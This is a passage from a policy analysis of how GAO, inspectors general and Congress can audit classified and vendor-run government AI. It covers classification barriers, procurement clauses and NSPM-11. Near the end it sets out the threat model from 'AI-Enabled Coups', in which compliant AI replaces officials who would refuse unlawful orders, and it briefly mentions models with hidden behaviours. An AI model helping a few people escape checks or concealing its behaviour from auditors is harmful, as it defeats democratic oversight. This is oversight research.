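The 2025 order that opened agencies' systems to DOGE covered only unclassified records. An auditor of classified AI needs both a legal right to the records and permission to see classified information. The executive branch mostly decides who gets that permission, even among its own overseers.

### How the circle narrows

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to flag suspicious messages for its analysts. Who can check the model depends on how tightly the agency restricts information about it.

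Ordinary classification has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a disclosure could do. To see classified information, a person needs a clearance for its level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that their work requires it. Auditors can meet all three conditions. Inspectors general and GAO have cleared staff, and members of Congress don't need clearances, although their aides do. Need to know is the hardest condition to meet, since officials at the audited agency usually decide whether an auditor has it.

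The agency can go further and put the model in a special access program, which is open only to people on an approved list. A Top Secret clearance is not enough to get on the list. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that monitors classification, can also be restricted. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, an agency can limit ISOO's access to the office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs. The Pentagon must report on its special access programs every year to the armed services and appropriations committees in each chamber of Congress.

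The Secretary of Defense can waive the written report on a program if the report would harm national security. The secretary must still inform the chair and ranking member of each defense committee, and usually does so in person. Their colleagues may not know that the program exists.

Covert action, which means influencing events abroad while hiding the American role, has its own reporting rule. The President normally reports it to the two intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may limit the report to eight people: the two parties' leaders in each chamber, and the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee. Since 2010, the President has had to give written reasons for this limit. Within 180 days, the President must either inform both full committees or explain why the limit is still essential.

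| Restriction | Who keeps access in Congress | Inspectors general | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance and need to know | Committees with jurisdiction and their cleared staff | The agency's own | Cleared staff, with large exceptions at intelligence agencies |
| Special access program | Defense or intelligence committees | The agency's own, once on the list | Cleared staff, if the Pentagon agrees |
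| Waived program | Chairs and ranking members of the defense committees | The agency's own, once on the list | The same, if GAO learns of the program |
| Notice to eight leaders | Those eight | The agency's own | None |

Where access is most restricted, an intelligence agency's own inspector general may be the only auditor left. The CIA's inspector general has a right to the agency's records, but the director can stop an audit to protect vital national security interests. The director must then send the reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days. The Secretary of Defense has a similar power over the Pentagon's inspector general.

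### What GAO can see

GAO told Congress in 2001 that it had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s, when it stopped because it lacked access. In 2010 Congress required the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to write rules for GAO's access to them. ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), a directive known as ICD 114, set those rules.

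The directive tells agencies to cooperate with GAO "to the fullest extent possible" and forbids blanket refusals, but it makes a broad exception for core intelligence work, which covers collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence and funding. When GAO audits this work, agencies generally should not give it information that falls within the purview of the intelligence committees. Agencies may never give GAO information on covert action or on intelligence sources and methods.

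A model that picks out suspicious messages is an analytical technique, so GAO probably could not test it. But the directive says agencies should generally give GAO information about how a government-wide program is run. GAO could argue that a shared AI platform is such a program, and ask what it costs, which agencies use it and whether they trained their staff. GAO might then be able to audit almost everything about the platform except the accuracy of its answers.

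Data sharing between agencies makes it harder for GAO to get access to information. Under ICD 114, each agency decides only on requests for information it originated. If GAO asks for information that came from another agency, the agency holding it must refer GAO to the originator or obtain the originator's documented consent. GAO could therefore need permission from five agencies to review a model that one agency ran on its own records and those of four others. Customs and Border Protection got ICE to cut off an inspector general's access in much the same way, but ICD 114 makes the practice a written rule.

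An agency that refuses a GAO request must justify the refusal in writing. GAO can at least show this justification to Congress when the exception for foreign intelligence stops it from suing. The exceptions for core intelligence come from the directive, not from the 2010 law, so a future director could narrow them by amending the directive, after consulting the head of GAO and notifying Congress.

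The Pentagon has a separate rule for special access programs. Its 2010 directive let cleared GAO staff into a program only if the department's central office for such programs, which also protects them, agreed.

### Surveillance without warrants

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that the law normally required. The agency also collected records of phone calls and emails in bulk. Inspectors general from five agencies reconstructed who had known about the program and published an unclassified account in 2009.

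The White House controlled the list of people cleared to know about the program. One lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the early opinions supporting it from the Justice Department office that advises the government on what is legal, while his supervisor did not know the program existed. Lawyers cleared in 2003 found serious flaws in his analysis. The NSA's inspector general did not get access until August 2002, ten months after the program began.

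NSA leaders briefed members of Congress on the program 17 times before the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005. At first, they briefed only the heads of the intelligence committees. Defenders of the program argued that leaders of both parties had heard about it repeatedly and could have objected.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the ranking Democrat on the Senate committee, objected in a July 2003 letter to Vice President Cheney. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", and he felt unable to evaluate the program because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a copy of the letter but could not show it to colleagues who might have helped him.

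Rockefeller would have had even more trouble overseeing an AI system. Suppose officials told eight leaders that a model chose surveillance targets and was wrong only 1 percent of the time. To check that figure, the leaders would need a random sample of the model's choices and an expert to identify the errors. Without these, they could not interpret the evidence, even though they knew the system existed.

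### The Senate study on the CIA's network

In 2009 the Senate intelligence committee began studying how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA would not send its records to the Senate. Instead, it put more than six million pages on a computer network in a leased building in Virginia, where the committee's staff had to work. The CIA ran the network, but the staff had their own drive, which CIA employees were supposed to enter only for technical support.

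In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had already seen were missing. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, told the Senate in March 2014 that CIA personnel had removed about 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and about 50 more that May.

The Senate aides had also found drafts of the CIA's internal review of the records. The CIA thought the aides should not have had these drafts, and its employees searched the committee's part of the network to find out how they got them. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general reported that five CIA employees (two lawyers and three technical staff) had improperly accessed the committee's drive or caused others to do so. CIA security staff had also run keyword searches on the aides' email on the network. The inspector general found that the CIA had relied on inaccurate information when it asked the Justice Department to consider criminal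 charges against the aides.

A review board that the CIA appointed was more lenient and recommended no discipline, partly because the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed on rules for the network. The lack of clear rules is a poor excuse for reading an overseer's email, but it shows why an auditor would want such rules in writing.

Despite this arrangement, the committee completed a report of about 6,700 pages and published a summary of more than 500 pages in December 2014. But the CIA could see what its overseers were looking for and take evidence away from them. The staff noticed that documents were missing only because they had already seen some of them.

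Like the Senate's staff, an auditor of a classified AI model would probably have to work on the agency's network, because the agency would not let the model leave it. The risk of interference would be greater than it was for the staff. Auditors test a model by entering invented cases, each of which reveals the kind of fault they suspect. Officials who read those cases could correct the model's answers to them before the audit was finished. They could also delete logs that the auditor had not yet opened, and a missing log would be harder to notice than a missing document that someone remembered reading.

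### From the 2024 memorandum to NSPM-11

President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. The memorandum favored integration on the grounds that a shared general-purpose system might do many jobs better than separate tools built for each. It told the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence to help agencies buy and share such systems while keeping "appropriate controls on sensitive data".

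A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the rules for overseeing those systems. It banned nine kinds of use, some with exceptions. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. It classed other uses as high-impact and required safeguards for them, such as realistic testing and, where practicable, an independent review. An agency had to presume that a use was high-impact if the AI significantly influenced whether officials labeled someone a suspected terrorist.

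Each agency had to list its high-impact uses every year and send the list to the President's national security adviser. An official who waived a safeguard had to tell the adviser within three days. Privacy officers had to include waivers in the reports that the law already required them to send to Congress, as far as they could while protecting sources and methods.

The public would have learned much less. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence each had to publish the total number of waivers and how many were active, but these totals would not have shown which systems the waivers covered. The framework also did not require agencies to send their inventories to Congress. It mainly helped White House staff and officials inside the agencies, although an inspector general could have asked to see an agency's inventory.

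On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets new rules for vendors and rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", presumably including the framework. It gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems. A classified annex was due by the same date.

| Subject | October 2024 | June 2026 |
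|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine kinds, some with exceptions | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A published list with required safeguards | Left to the new policy |
| Inventory | Yearly, to the national security adviser | Left to the new policy |
| Waived safeguards | Reported to the adviser, with totals published | Left to the new policy |
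| Who answers for the AI | Agency heads, chief AI officers, governance boards and privacy officers | Commanders and agency heads |
| Sharing between agencies | Guidance on sharing tools | Joint exchanges of data and models |

The new policy could restore much of what the framework required. It must include "implementation and reporting requirements" and be as consistent as is appropriate with Vought's rules for civilian agencies, which require an inventory and safeguards. But NSPM-11 doesn't specify who should receive the reports or whether officials must publish the policy, whereas NSM-25 required its framework to be public. The White House does not appear to have published the policy by early December 2026, though it may have issued one privately. The annex is classified, so the public could learn at most that it exists.

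The replacement makes auditing harder for inspectors general, who compare what an agency did with what the rules required. ODNI's AI directive for the intelligence agencies, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, is meant to advance NSM-25 and the framework. Under NSPM-11, those agencies must update their policies once the new guidance is out. Until they do, an agency could argue that an old requirement lapsed with the framework, and its inspector general might struggle to prove otherwise.

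#### Who writes the new rules

OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems are responsible for the policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) reorganized the committee the same month. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. Its four members act through the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the federal government as a whole, and a deputy to the NSA's director.

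NSPM-12 directs the committee to hold the owners of national security systems accountable for protecting them, and to represent those owners' requirements before Congress and the joint council of inspectors general. These duties can conflict, as can the chief AI officers' duties to control AI and promote it. The committee's members know the systems better than any outsider could, but most come from organizations that run such systems.

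Each agency must also keep a yearly inventory of its national security systems and let the NSA's director see it. This inventory need not mention AI. At a minimum, an agency has to count its systems and identify which are national security systems.

#### Continuity or retreat?

The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents the memorandum as a way to give soldiers and intelligence staff the best AI while ensuring responsible use. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, instead accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

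In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, two former officials were more positive than the center but still wanted Congress involved. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, found "more continuity than change" because both presidents kept human commanders responsible for AI. He was less sure that anyone trusted this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, noted that Biden had relied on a civilian standards body to test leading models, while Trump's approach brings testing inside the security agencies. Nguyen wants Congress to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law and fund independent evaluation.

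Horowitz is right that the principle of command responsibility survived. But a commander can be fully responsible for a model that nobody outside the command can check. Overseers also need lists, test results and logs, which NSPM-11 left for later.

It may still produce some useful evidence. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor what a system does and correct it. That would be hard to do without logs. The NSA, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence also had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI. If every agency tested its models the same way and kept the results, an inspector general could compare them, much as Congress compared agencies' data centers.

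### The joint exchanges

NSPM-11 required the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA's director, and the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" by the same October date. These exchanges are for tasks that national security agencies have in common, and agencies should be able to reach them from several enclaves (separately secured networks). For example, the NSA might offer a translation model that both the CIA and the Army could use.

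An exchange could save agencies from each having to test the same model, as GSA's testing does for the agencies on USAi. It could also give auditors a catalog of shared models and their users. But NSPM-11 sets no rules on what the exchanges must log or which auditors may see the logs.

No single inspector general clearly covers the whole arrangement. The CIA, the NSA and the Energy Department each have their own inspector general. The intelligence community's inspector general can examine programs under the Director of National Intelligence. Those would include part of an exchange, but probably not the Army's use of it. The Pentagon's inspector general could examine the Army's use but not the CIA's.

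Training on classified data can limit who may audit a model, a problem that USAi doesn't have. NSM-25 warned of "data spillage", in which an AI system reveals parts of its training data. If agencies trained a model on records from three special access programs, they might have to protect the model as strictly as all three. An auditor would then have to be on three access lists to test it. Agencies could avoid this by training shared models only on data that every user may see. Those models would be trained on less information, but far more auditors could examine them.

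### When a civilian tool becomes a national security system

Take the woman whose benefit claim set off a fraud alert after she changed her name. Suppose an intelligence agency copies the benefits agency's name-matching tool to look for people with false identities, and the copy flags her as a possible security threat. The same software now has two sets of overseers:

| | Benefits agency's tool | Intelligence agency's copy |
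|---|---|---|
| Public inventory | The agency must list it | OMB excludes it |
| Safeguards | Vought's rules, if it is high-impact | Whatever the new policy requires |
| Inspector general | The benefits agency's | The intelligence agency's |
| GAO | Full right to records | ICD 114, with its exception for core intelligence |
| The woman | Notice and time to respond before a record match can stop her payment | Probably no notice |

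The last row follows from the 1988 matching law, which exempts matches for foreign counterintelligence. Under the 2024 framework, flagging her as a threat would have been presumed high-impact if it could affect her job or liberty. The benefits agency's inspector general could find a fault in the original tool without ever learning that the intelligence agency had copied it, so nobody would tell the intelligence agency to correct its version.

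Moving a dataset has a similar effect. If Social Security gave an intelligence agency a copy of its records, auditors could still examine the original, but they would find it much harder to learn what the other agency had done with the copy, or whether it had updated the woman's name.

The law defines a national security system by how it is used or protected, so an agency can't turn a tool into one just by relabeling it. The definition covers systems used for intelligence, code-breaking, military command or weapons, and others that are critical to military or intelligence missions. It excludes routine business software such as payroll from that last group. But it also covers any system that an agency protects at all times as classified, so a routine tool on a classified network could qualify.

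Civilian agencies have many borderline cases. NSPM-12 told the Committee on National Security Systems to set up a working group to decide which of their systems count as national security systems. Agencies need to know this to follow the right security rules, but the decisions could also take AI uses off the public inventory, much as OMB's narrower definition of a data center took facilities out of its reporting rules. Obama's 2009 order bans classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't easily check whether agencies follow it or the similar ban in OMB's inventory rules.

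### The case for secrecy

Secrecy can save lives. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whom the FBI arrested in 1994, had sold Moscow the names of Soviet officials who were spying for the United States, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten people he betrayed. The need-to-know rule exists because clearances don't stop people like Ames, who had one. It reduces the number of people who could sell a name by limiting who knows it.

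AI gives officials more reasons to be cautious. An adversary who learned which commercial model an agency used, and what instructions the agency gave it, could obtain the same model and rewrite messages until none triggered an alert. NSM-25 warned that AI can extract "previously inaccessible insight from redacted and anonymized data". A redacted audit may therefore reveal more today than it would have ten years ago.

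Employees can also leak secrets by typing them into the wrong tool. *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), a notice from the classification office ISOO, gives agencies guidance on handling classified information with AI and calls for "clear, responsible guardrails".

These are strong arguments against publishing details of a classified model, but weaker ones against showing them to cleared auditors. If 5,000 analysts can use a model, adding five auditors increases the number of people with access by 0.1 percent. An auditor may be a greater risk than a typical analyst, because auditors see how a whole system works and may know about several programs. Even so, an agency that opens a model to thousands of people on other agencies' networks will have trouble arguing that five more are too many. The argument is much stronger for a program known to only 40 people, where five auditors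 would increase that number by 12.5 percent.

Officials also complain about too much secrecy. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot program that will use AI to manage its classified and other sensitive information. In a memo, the department blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" and said they were "endangering" its mission (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

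If AI helps decide what is classified, its mistakes will affect who can oversee everything else. It could keep ordinary records from auditors by classifying too much, or expose a source by classifying too little. An inspector general could check a random sample of its decisions, but their staff would need access to every document in the sample, including any that the model had wrongly restricted.

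## Evidence held by contractors

An auditor with a clear legal right to an agency's records may find that the agency doesn't have the ones the audit needs. This is likely when an agency buys AI as a service, meaning the vendor runs the model and the agency sends it requests. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases in depth and found that most of the contracts were for services.

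Under such a contract, the vendor has the model's parameters, training data and version history, and often its own request logs. The agency has its instructions to the model, its thresholds, the cases it sent, the decisions it made and, if it saved them, the model's answers.

In the earlier example of the woman who changed her name, the benefits agency could tell its inspector general that the model had rated her claim "high", but only the vendor could say whether it had changed the model the night before. The contract largely determines whether the vendor has to answer.

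### The terms that decide an auditor's access

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), an OMB memorandum known as M-25-22, sets rules for how agencies buy AI. Contracts must have terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and vendor lock-in, which is dependence on a single supplier. Agencies should test AI before they buy it and throughout its use, with test data that the vendor can't see. According to the National Law Review, the rules apply to solicitations issued from about October 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, so many older contracts may lack these terms.

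M-25-22 leaves the wording of most terms to agencies. In 2026 GSA wrote a standard clause for its own contracts. It published drafts in March and June, received more than 75 comments on the second, and put the final version into effect on October 19. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its regulations, so the agency can rescind it without formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to.

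The March draft covered all AI systems, but the adopted clause covers only large language models and products in which they are a material feature. The Small Business Administration's loan model would probably fall outside it. Will reported that the clause also generally doesn't apply when a contractor uses a language model internally and the government never receives or opens the tool. If an agency hired a company to review claims, the company could therefore have a chatbot read them and send back only the conclusions without falling under the clause, unless the contracting officer had decided to apply it.

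#### Data rights and logs

An agency needs rights to a model's outputs before it can share them freely. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a service that used aerial images to find buildings damaged in disasters. FEMA officials told GAO that they couldn't share the results with other federal agencies or the states because they hadn't obtained the rights to do so when they signed the contract. FEMA's inspector general could still have demanded the results, but a state auditor might have had no way to get them.

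The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government ownership of everything it put into a model and everything that came out, including logs. The adopted clause excludes "technical system-level generated information" from outputs, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The woman's claim and the model's answer should still belong to the government, but it is less clear who owns the entry that records which version of the model answered. GSA also defined "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works, but a version number alone might not reveal enough to qualify.

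Ownership doesn't help if the vendor has deleted the log. The March draft required vendors to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, but a wrongly stopped payment isn't a security incident. It also required them to delete all government data when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. Deletion protects privacy, but it would destroy evidence that an auditor might want two years later. An agency that expects an audit should specify in its order how long the vendor must keep logs and who receives them at the end.

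#### Changes to the model

Under the adopted clause, a vendor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety limits, or makes answers worse or less truthful. This gives an auditor a dated record of some changes, but the vendor decides which ones are serious enough to report.

The vendor also doesn't have to report improvements under this rule, though these matter to auditors too. Suppose an update makes the model better at spotting fraud overall but more suspicious of mismatched names. The vendor might reasonably consider this an improvement and not report it, while the agency stops payments to more people who recently changed their names after marrying. An auditor would want to know about every change and when it was made.

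The March draft went further. It would have required a vendor, before withdrawing a model, to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for 30 days after a major change or 15 days after a minor one. An auditor could have used that time to run the same claims through both versions.

#### Testing

The adopted clause gives the government the right to run automated tests of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing. It also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor can't use its standard terms to forbid these tests.

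This partly solves a problem GAO could face with test cases. An agency might still refuse to run the woman's claim again under her old name, but it would have trouble blaming the vendor. The right belongs to "the Government", and the clause's testing language doesn't name auditors. An inspector general works inside the agency and so has a good argument for using that right, but GAO would probably have to ask the agency to run the test.

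#### Trade secrets

Vendors worry that documents they give the government will reach their competitors. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft of the clause excused contractors from disclosing source code, model weights (parameters) or trade secrets. The March draft had no such exemption, though it called only for documents vendors already had.

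The exemption would matter mainly to an auditor who suspected that a model had a hidden behavior, because few others need its parameters. Federal employees already face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets without authorization.

The auditor can examine some models without asking the vendor. The adopted clause defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are public, and a fully open model as one whose code and training data are public too. If the benefits agency used an open-weight model and recorded the version, its inspector general could run that version on another computer years later, even if the vendor had gone out of business.

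#### Clauses for auditors

For most negotiated contracts above a set value, federal contracting law gives GAO the right to examine contractor records that directly pertain to the contract. An AI model's version history during the contract would probably qualify, but the data the company used to train the model years earlier might not.

This right has two weaknesses for AI. The law doesn't require a contractor to create or keep a record just so that GAO can examine it. And for commercial products, the right generally covers the company that signed the contract but not its suppliers. When an agency buys a model through a reseller, GAO might be entitled to the reseller's invoices but not to the developer's logs.

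The vendor must pass GSA's clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a language model that handles government data. That could oblige a developer to protect the data and report changes, but it wouldn't by itself let GAO inspect the developer's records.

An inspector general can subpoena the developer even without a contract clause granting access. If the company resists, the inspector general has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the logs may no longer exist by the time it does.

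### What GAO found about AI purchases

GAO interviewed officials at the General Services Administration and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. It took its 13 purchases from all of these except Commerce and read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Officials at all five agencies described problems in the same six areas:

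| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Too few experts | VA officials struggled to set criteria for choosing the vendor of a tool that helps assess benefit claims. |
| Data and intellectual property rights | FEMA couldn't share the results of its damage assessments. |
| Slow purchasing | VA leaders said that a standard contract can take two years. |
| Unclear requirements and terms | Project Maven, which finds possible military targets in images, began without well-defined requirements, so officials couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. |
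| Testing | Officials at the government's standards institute said that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet. |
| Price | A proposal to the Army for targeting AI would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year. The Army rejected it. |

GAO chose the purchases for variety, so this sample can't show how common each problem is across the government. But GAO found the same six problems at agencies that do very different work, including some of the most experienced buyers of AI.

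Agencies often had to choose between buying AI quickly and getting good contract terms. FEMA needed a tool quickly to help communities write disaster plans, so it used an existing contract and then couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. In one GSA purchase, the vendor of the agency's building maintenance software offered a chatbot as an extra that officials hadn't asked for. An agency that gets AI this way has had little reason to negotiate AI terms, so an auditor may find none in the contract.

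Shared contracts could ease this, since GSA can negotiate a good term once for every agency. But if GSA forgets to require logs, 40 agencies that order from the same agreement may all lack them.

The Defense Department buys some AI through other transaction agreements, which mostly fall outside the federal purchasing rules. These agreements attract companies that don't usually sell to the government, but they don't always include the standard oversight provisions, so officials have to negotiate for those provisions. In July 2025 the department signed four such agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with leading AI companies. GAO had warned that agreements of this kind could reduce accountability and transparency.

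Agencies also lose what they learn when they don't record it. FEMA officials noticed that the damage model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling and told the vendor, but didn't document the problem. FEMA kept the vendor for another year before retiring the tool. Another FEMA office using the contract might never have heard about the fault, and an auditor could not have found it in FEMA's files.

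GAO recommended that Defense, Homeland Security, GSA and VA require officials to record such lessons and send them to a shared GSA repository. All four agreed. If the agencies include contract clauses in what they send, as GAO suggested, an auditor could use the repository to see which agencies had secured logs and testing rights.

### Security approval for cloud products

Agencies also receive evidence about vendors through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a GSA program that reviews the security of a cloud product so that many agencies can reuse the result. On the traditional path, the vendor writes a long plan that describes each safeguard, and an independent assessor tests the safeguards and reports the results. The vendor then sends regular updates on weaknesses it hasn't fixed. An agency's official reads this material before signing an authorization to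 operate, and the agency's inspector general can ask for whatever the official received.

In 2025 GSA started a faster path called FedRAMP 20x. It replaces much of the written description with a shorter list of security goals. Vendors rely largely on automated checks to show that they meet these goals, and they no longer need an agency to sponsor them.

One rule, for example, requires every administrator to log in with more than a password. On the traditional path, an auditor might read a paragraph about the rule and the results of a test an assessor ran on a few accounts last spring. Under 20x, the auditor might get a result from this morning that covers every account, in a format that makes vendors easy to compare.

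A daily check by the vendor's software is better evidence than a long written plan if the check works. But if the software leaves out a group of old accounts, it could report a perfect result every day. An auditor therefore needs to see how the check works as well as its result, and needs staff who can read the code. The written plans explained how the parts of a system fitted together, though they were often dull and out of date.

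Dropping the sponsor removes a delay that kept many small vendors out. It also means no agency has to examine the product closely before others rely on it. Login.gov's customers relied on GSA in much the same way.

Neither path tests whether an AI model gives good answers.

### The vendor as a check

A vendor can also limit what an agency does with AI by refusing to sell, writing limits into the contract, training the model to refuse certain requests, or switching the service off. In 2026 Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how far a company could restrict the government's use of its AI.

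Anthropic was one of the four companies that signed agreements with the Defense Department in July 2025. The department later demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. When Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department banned the company's products from national security systems, and the administration told all federal agencies to stop using them. A federal judge later ruled the department's actions illegal.

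The dispute was still in court in late October, but civilian agencies were buying again. Wilkinson reported that GSA had negotiated a 40 percent discount on Claude for all agencies, with no minimum purchase, and that the company's relations with officials outside the Pentagon appeared solid.

In a March draft published soon after the break, GSA sided with the Pentagon. The draft would have licensed the government to use any AI it bought "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred a system from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. GSA dropped the broad license in June and limited the government to the uses described in each contract.

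#### NSPM-11's rules for vendors

For national security systems, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, instead requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that the memorandum also covers the power to "prevent use of" a system. An official could argue that this includes training a model to refuse some requests. As far as the law permits, officials must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies.

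These rules could help auditors. If a vendor needs approval for every material change, the government should have a record of each one before it happens, which is better than GSA's seven-day notice of changes for the worse. Agencies may also move models onto government computers, because a vendor that runs a model on its own computers can always turn it off. The agency would then hold the logs, and its inspector general would have a right to them without a subpoena. An inspector general from another agency would be worse off, because they could no longer subpoena the logs.

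#### Should a company have a veto?

The government has a strong case against giving companies a veto. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a company may have commercial reasons for the limits it chooses. A commander who used models from four vendors might have to follow four different sets of company rules, any of which could change. If a company could switch off a system during a military operation, soldiers on its own side could die because of a policy disagreement.

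Supporters of company limits can reply that "lawful" often means whatever the executive branch's lawyers have concluded, sometimes in secret, as with the warrantless surveillance that began in 2001. Companies also regularly turn down customers, and a limit that both sides signed isn't a veto.

The government has a much stronger argument against a company that shuts down a working system than against one that states its limits before signing. A shutdown breaks a promise on which people may depend, but if a company states its limits in advance, the government can buy from someone else. NSPM-11 bans the power to shut down a working system, but its rule on a "pattern of conduct" could also punish companies for stating their limits before signing.

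The government can also pressure civilian vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the adopted GSA clause but said it left "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The government may suspend a model at any time and may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she couldn't define.

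Vendors were never very good overseers. They lose money if they object to misuse, no law makes them report it to Congress, and they may not be able to see it. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, which barred a vendor's staff from reading government data except when strictly necessary. That protects people like the woman in the example, but a vendor that can't read prompts can't easily tell whether an agency is respecting the limits the vendor set.

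Even so, the public learned about the Pentagon's demand because a company refused it, not because an auditor reported it. If companies can no longer refuse, the only outside checks on these systems will be inspectors general, GAO, Congress and the courts. NSPM-11 applies to national security AI, where auditors outside the agency have the least access.

### When Congress asks the vendor

A congressional committee that can't get information from an agency can ask the agency's contractor instead. On November 20, 2026, President Trump made this harder. His order requires federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency "immediately" of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. If officials decide that executive privilege protects a communication, the contractor must follow instructions to withhold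 it. The order also covers subcontractors, so it could apply to a developer that sells through a reseller.

The administration can argue that executive privilege would protect little if contractors could waive it. But under the order, an agency also learns that Congress is asking about it, and officials get a say in what the vendor hands over. A vendor that depends on federal contracts would have little reason to resist them.

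GAO works for Congress, so officials may argue that the order covers its requests too. An executive order can't override GAO's statutory right to examine contractors' records, but a dispute over that right could take months. An inspector general's subpoena may now be the quickest way to get a vendor's logs, because it isn't a congressional request.

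## Who gains and who loses sight inside the executive branch

Since November 2026, contractors have had to tell the White House when Congress asks about their work, so the President's staff now learn of inquiries that only the contractor might have known about before. Joining agencies' AI systems similarly gives central officials a wider view. But the people who run individual programs can lose detailed knowledge that nobody at the center gains.

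### A wide view and a close one

OMB has every civilian agency's full AI inventory, GSA can see which models each agency uses on USAi, and the 2025 order on information silos could give White House staff access to much more. With this kind of access, OMB could find out that twelve agencies had bought the same faulty tool, which none of them could easily learn alone.

The center still wouldn't know what a claims examiner knows. Suppose an examiner at the benefits agency in the running example used to read every claim with a mismatched name. After a few hundred, she would know that most of these people had recently married. Once software stops the payments by itself, she no longer reads the files. GSA can count the software's requests and OMB has an inventory entry for it, but neither learns about the marriages.

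Officials in the middle also lose some visibility. A chief AI officer whose agency uses USAi has to ask GSA what has changed on the platform. A privacy officer can check a dataset before it leaves the agency but usually can't track what happens to the copy afterward.

Agencies also lose knowledge when people leave. Caputo (2026) points out in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the government is cutting its expert staff just as it adopts AI. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to close its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigated complaints about the department's programs. New staff can read a system's manual but may not know which complaint led to which safeguard.

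Democratic staff on the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC Minority Staff) visited Social Security, GSA and OPM in May and June 2025. Their report describes a pattern in which officials who questioned DOGE lost their posts and people linked to DOGE took jobs such as chief information officer, where they could approve each other's access to data. Hager (2025), in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*, also reported that members of the DOGE team at Social Security had moved into permanent jobs, including the agency's top technology posts.

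None of the three agencies told the committee's staff who was really in charge of major policy changes. GSA and OPM would not acknowledge that they had DOGE teams, although an executive order required them to have one. The staff could not tell whether the officials they met didn't know or wouldn't say.

### The argument about concentrated power

Some researchers fear that AI could let a handful of people run a government without anyone else being able to stop them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the general case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025): people who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and advanced AI could remove that need. Applied to federal agencies, the argument goes roughly like this:

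1. A president needs many officials to carry out orders, and some of them will refuse an unlawful order or report it.
2. AI can do those officials' work, and by default it will neither refuse nor report.
3. When agencies share data, models and platforms, a few people can direct that AI across the whole government.
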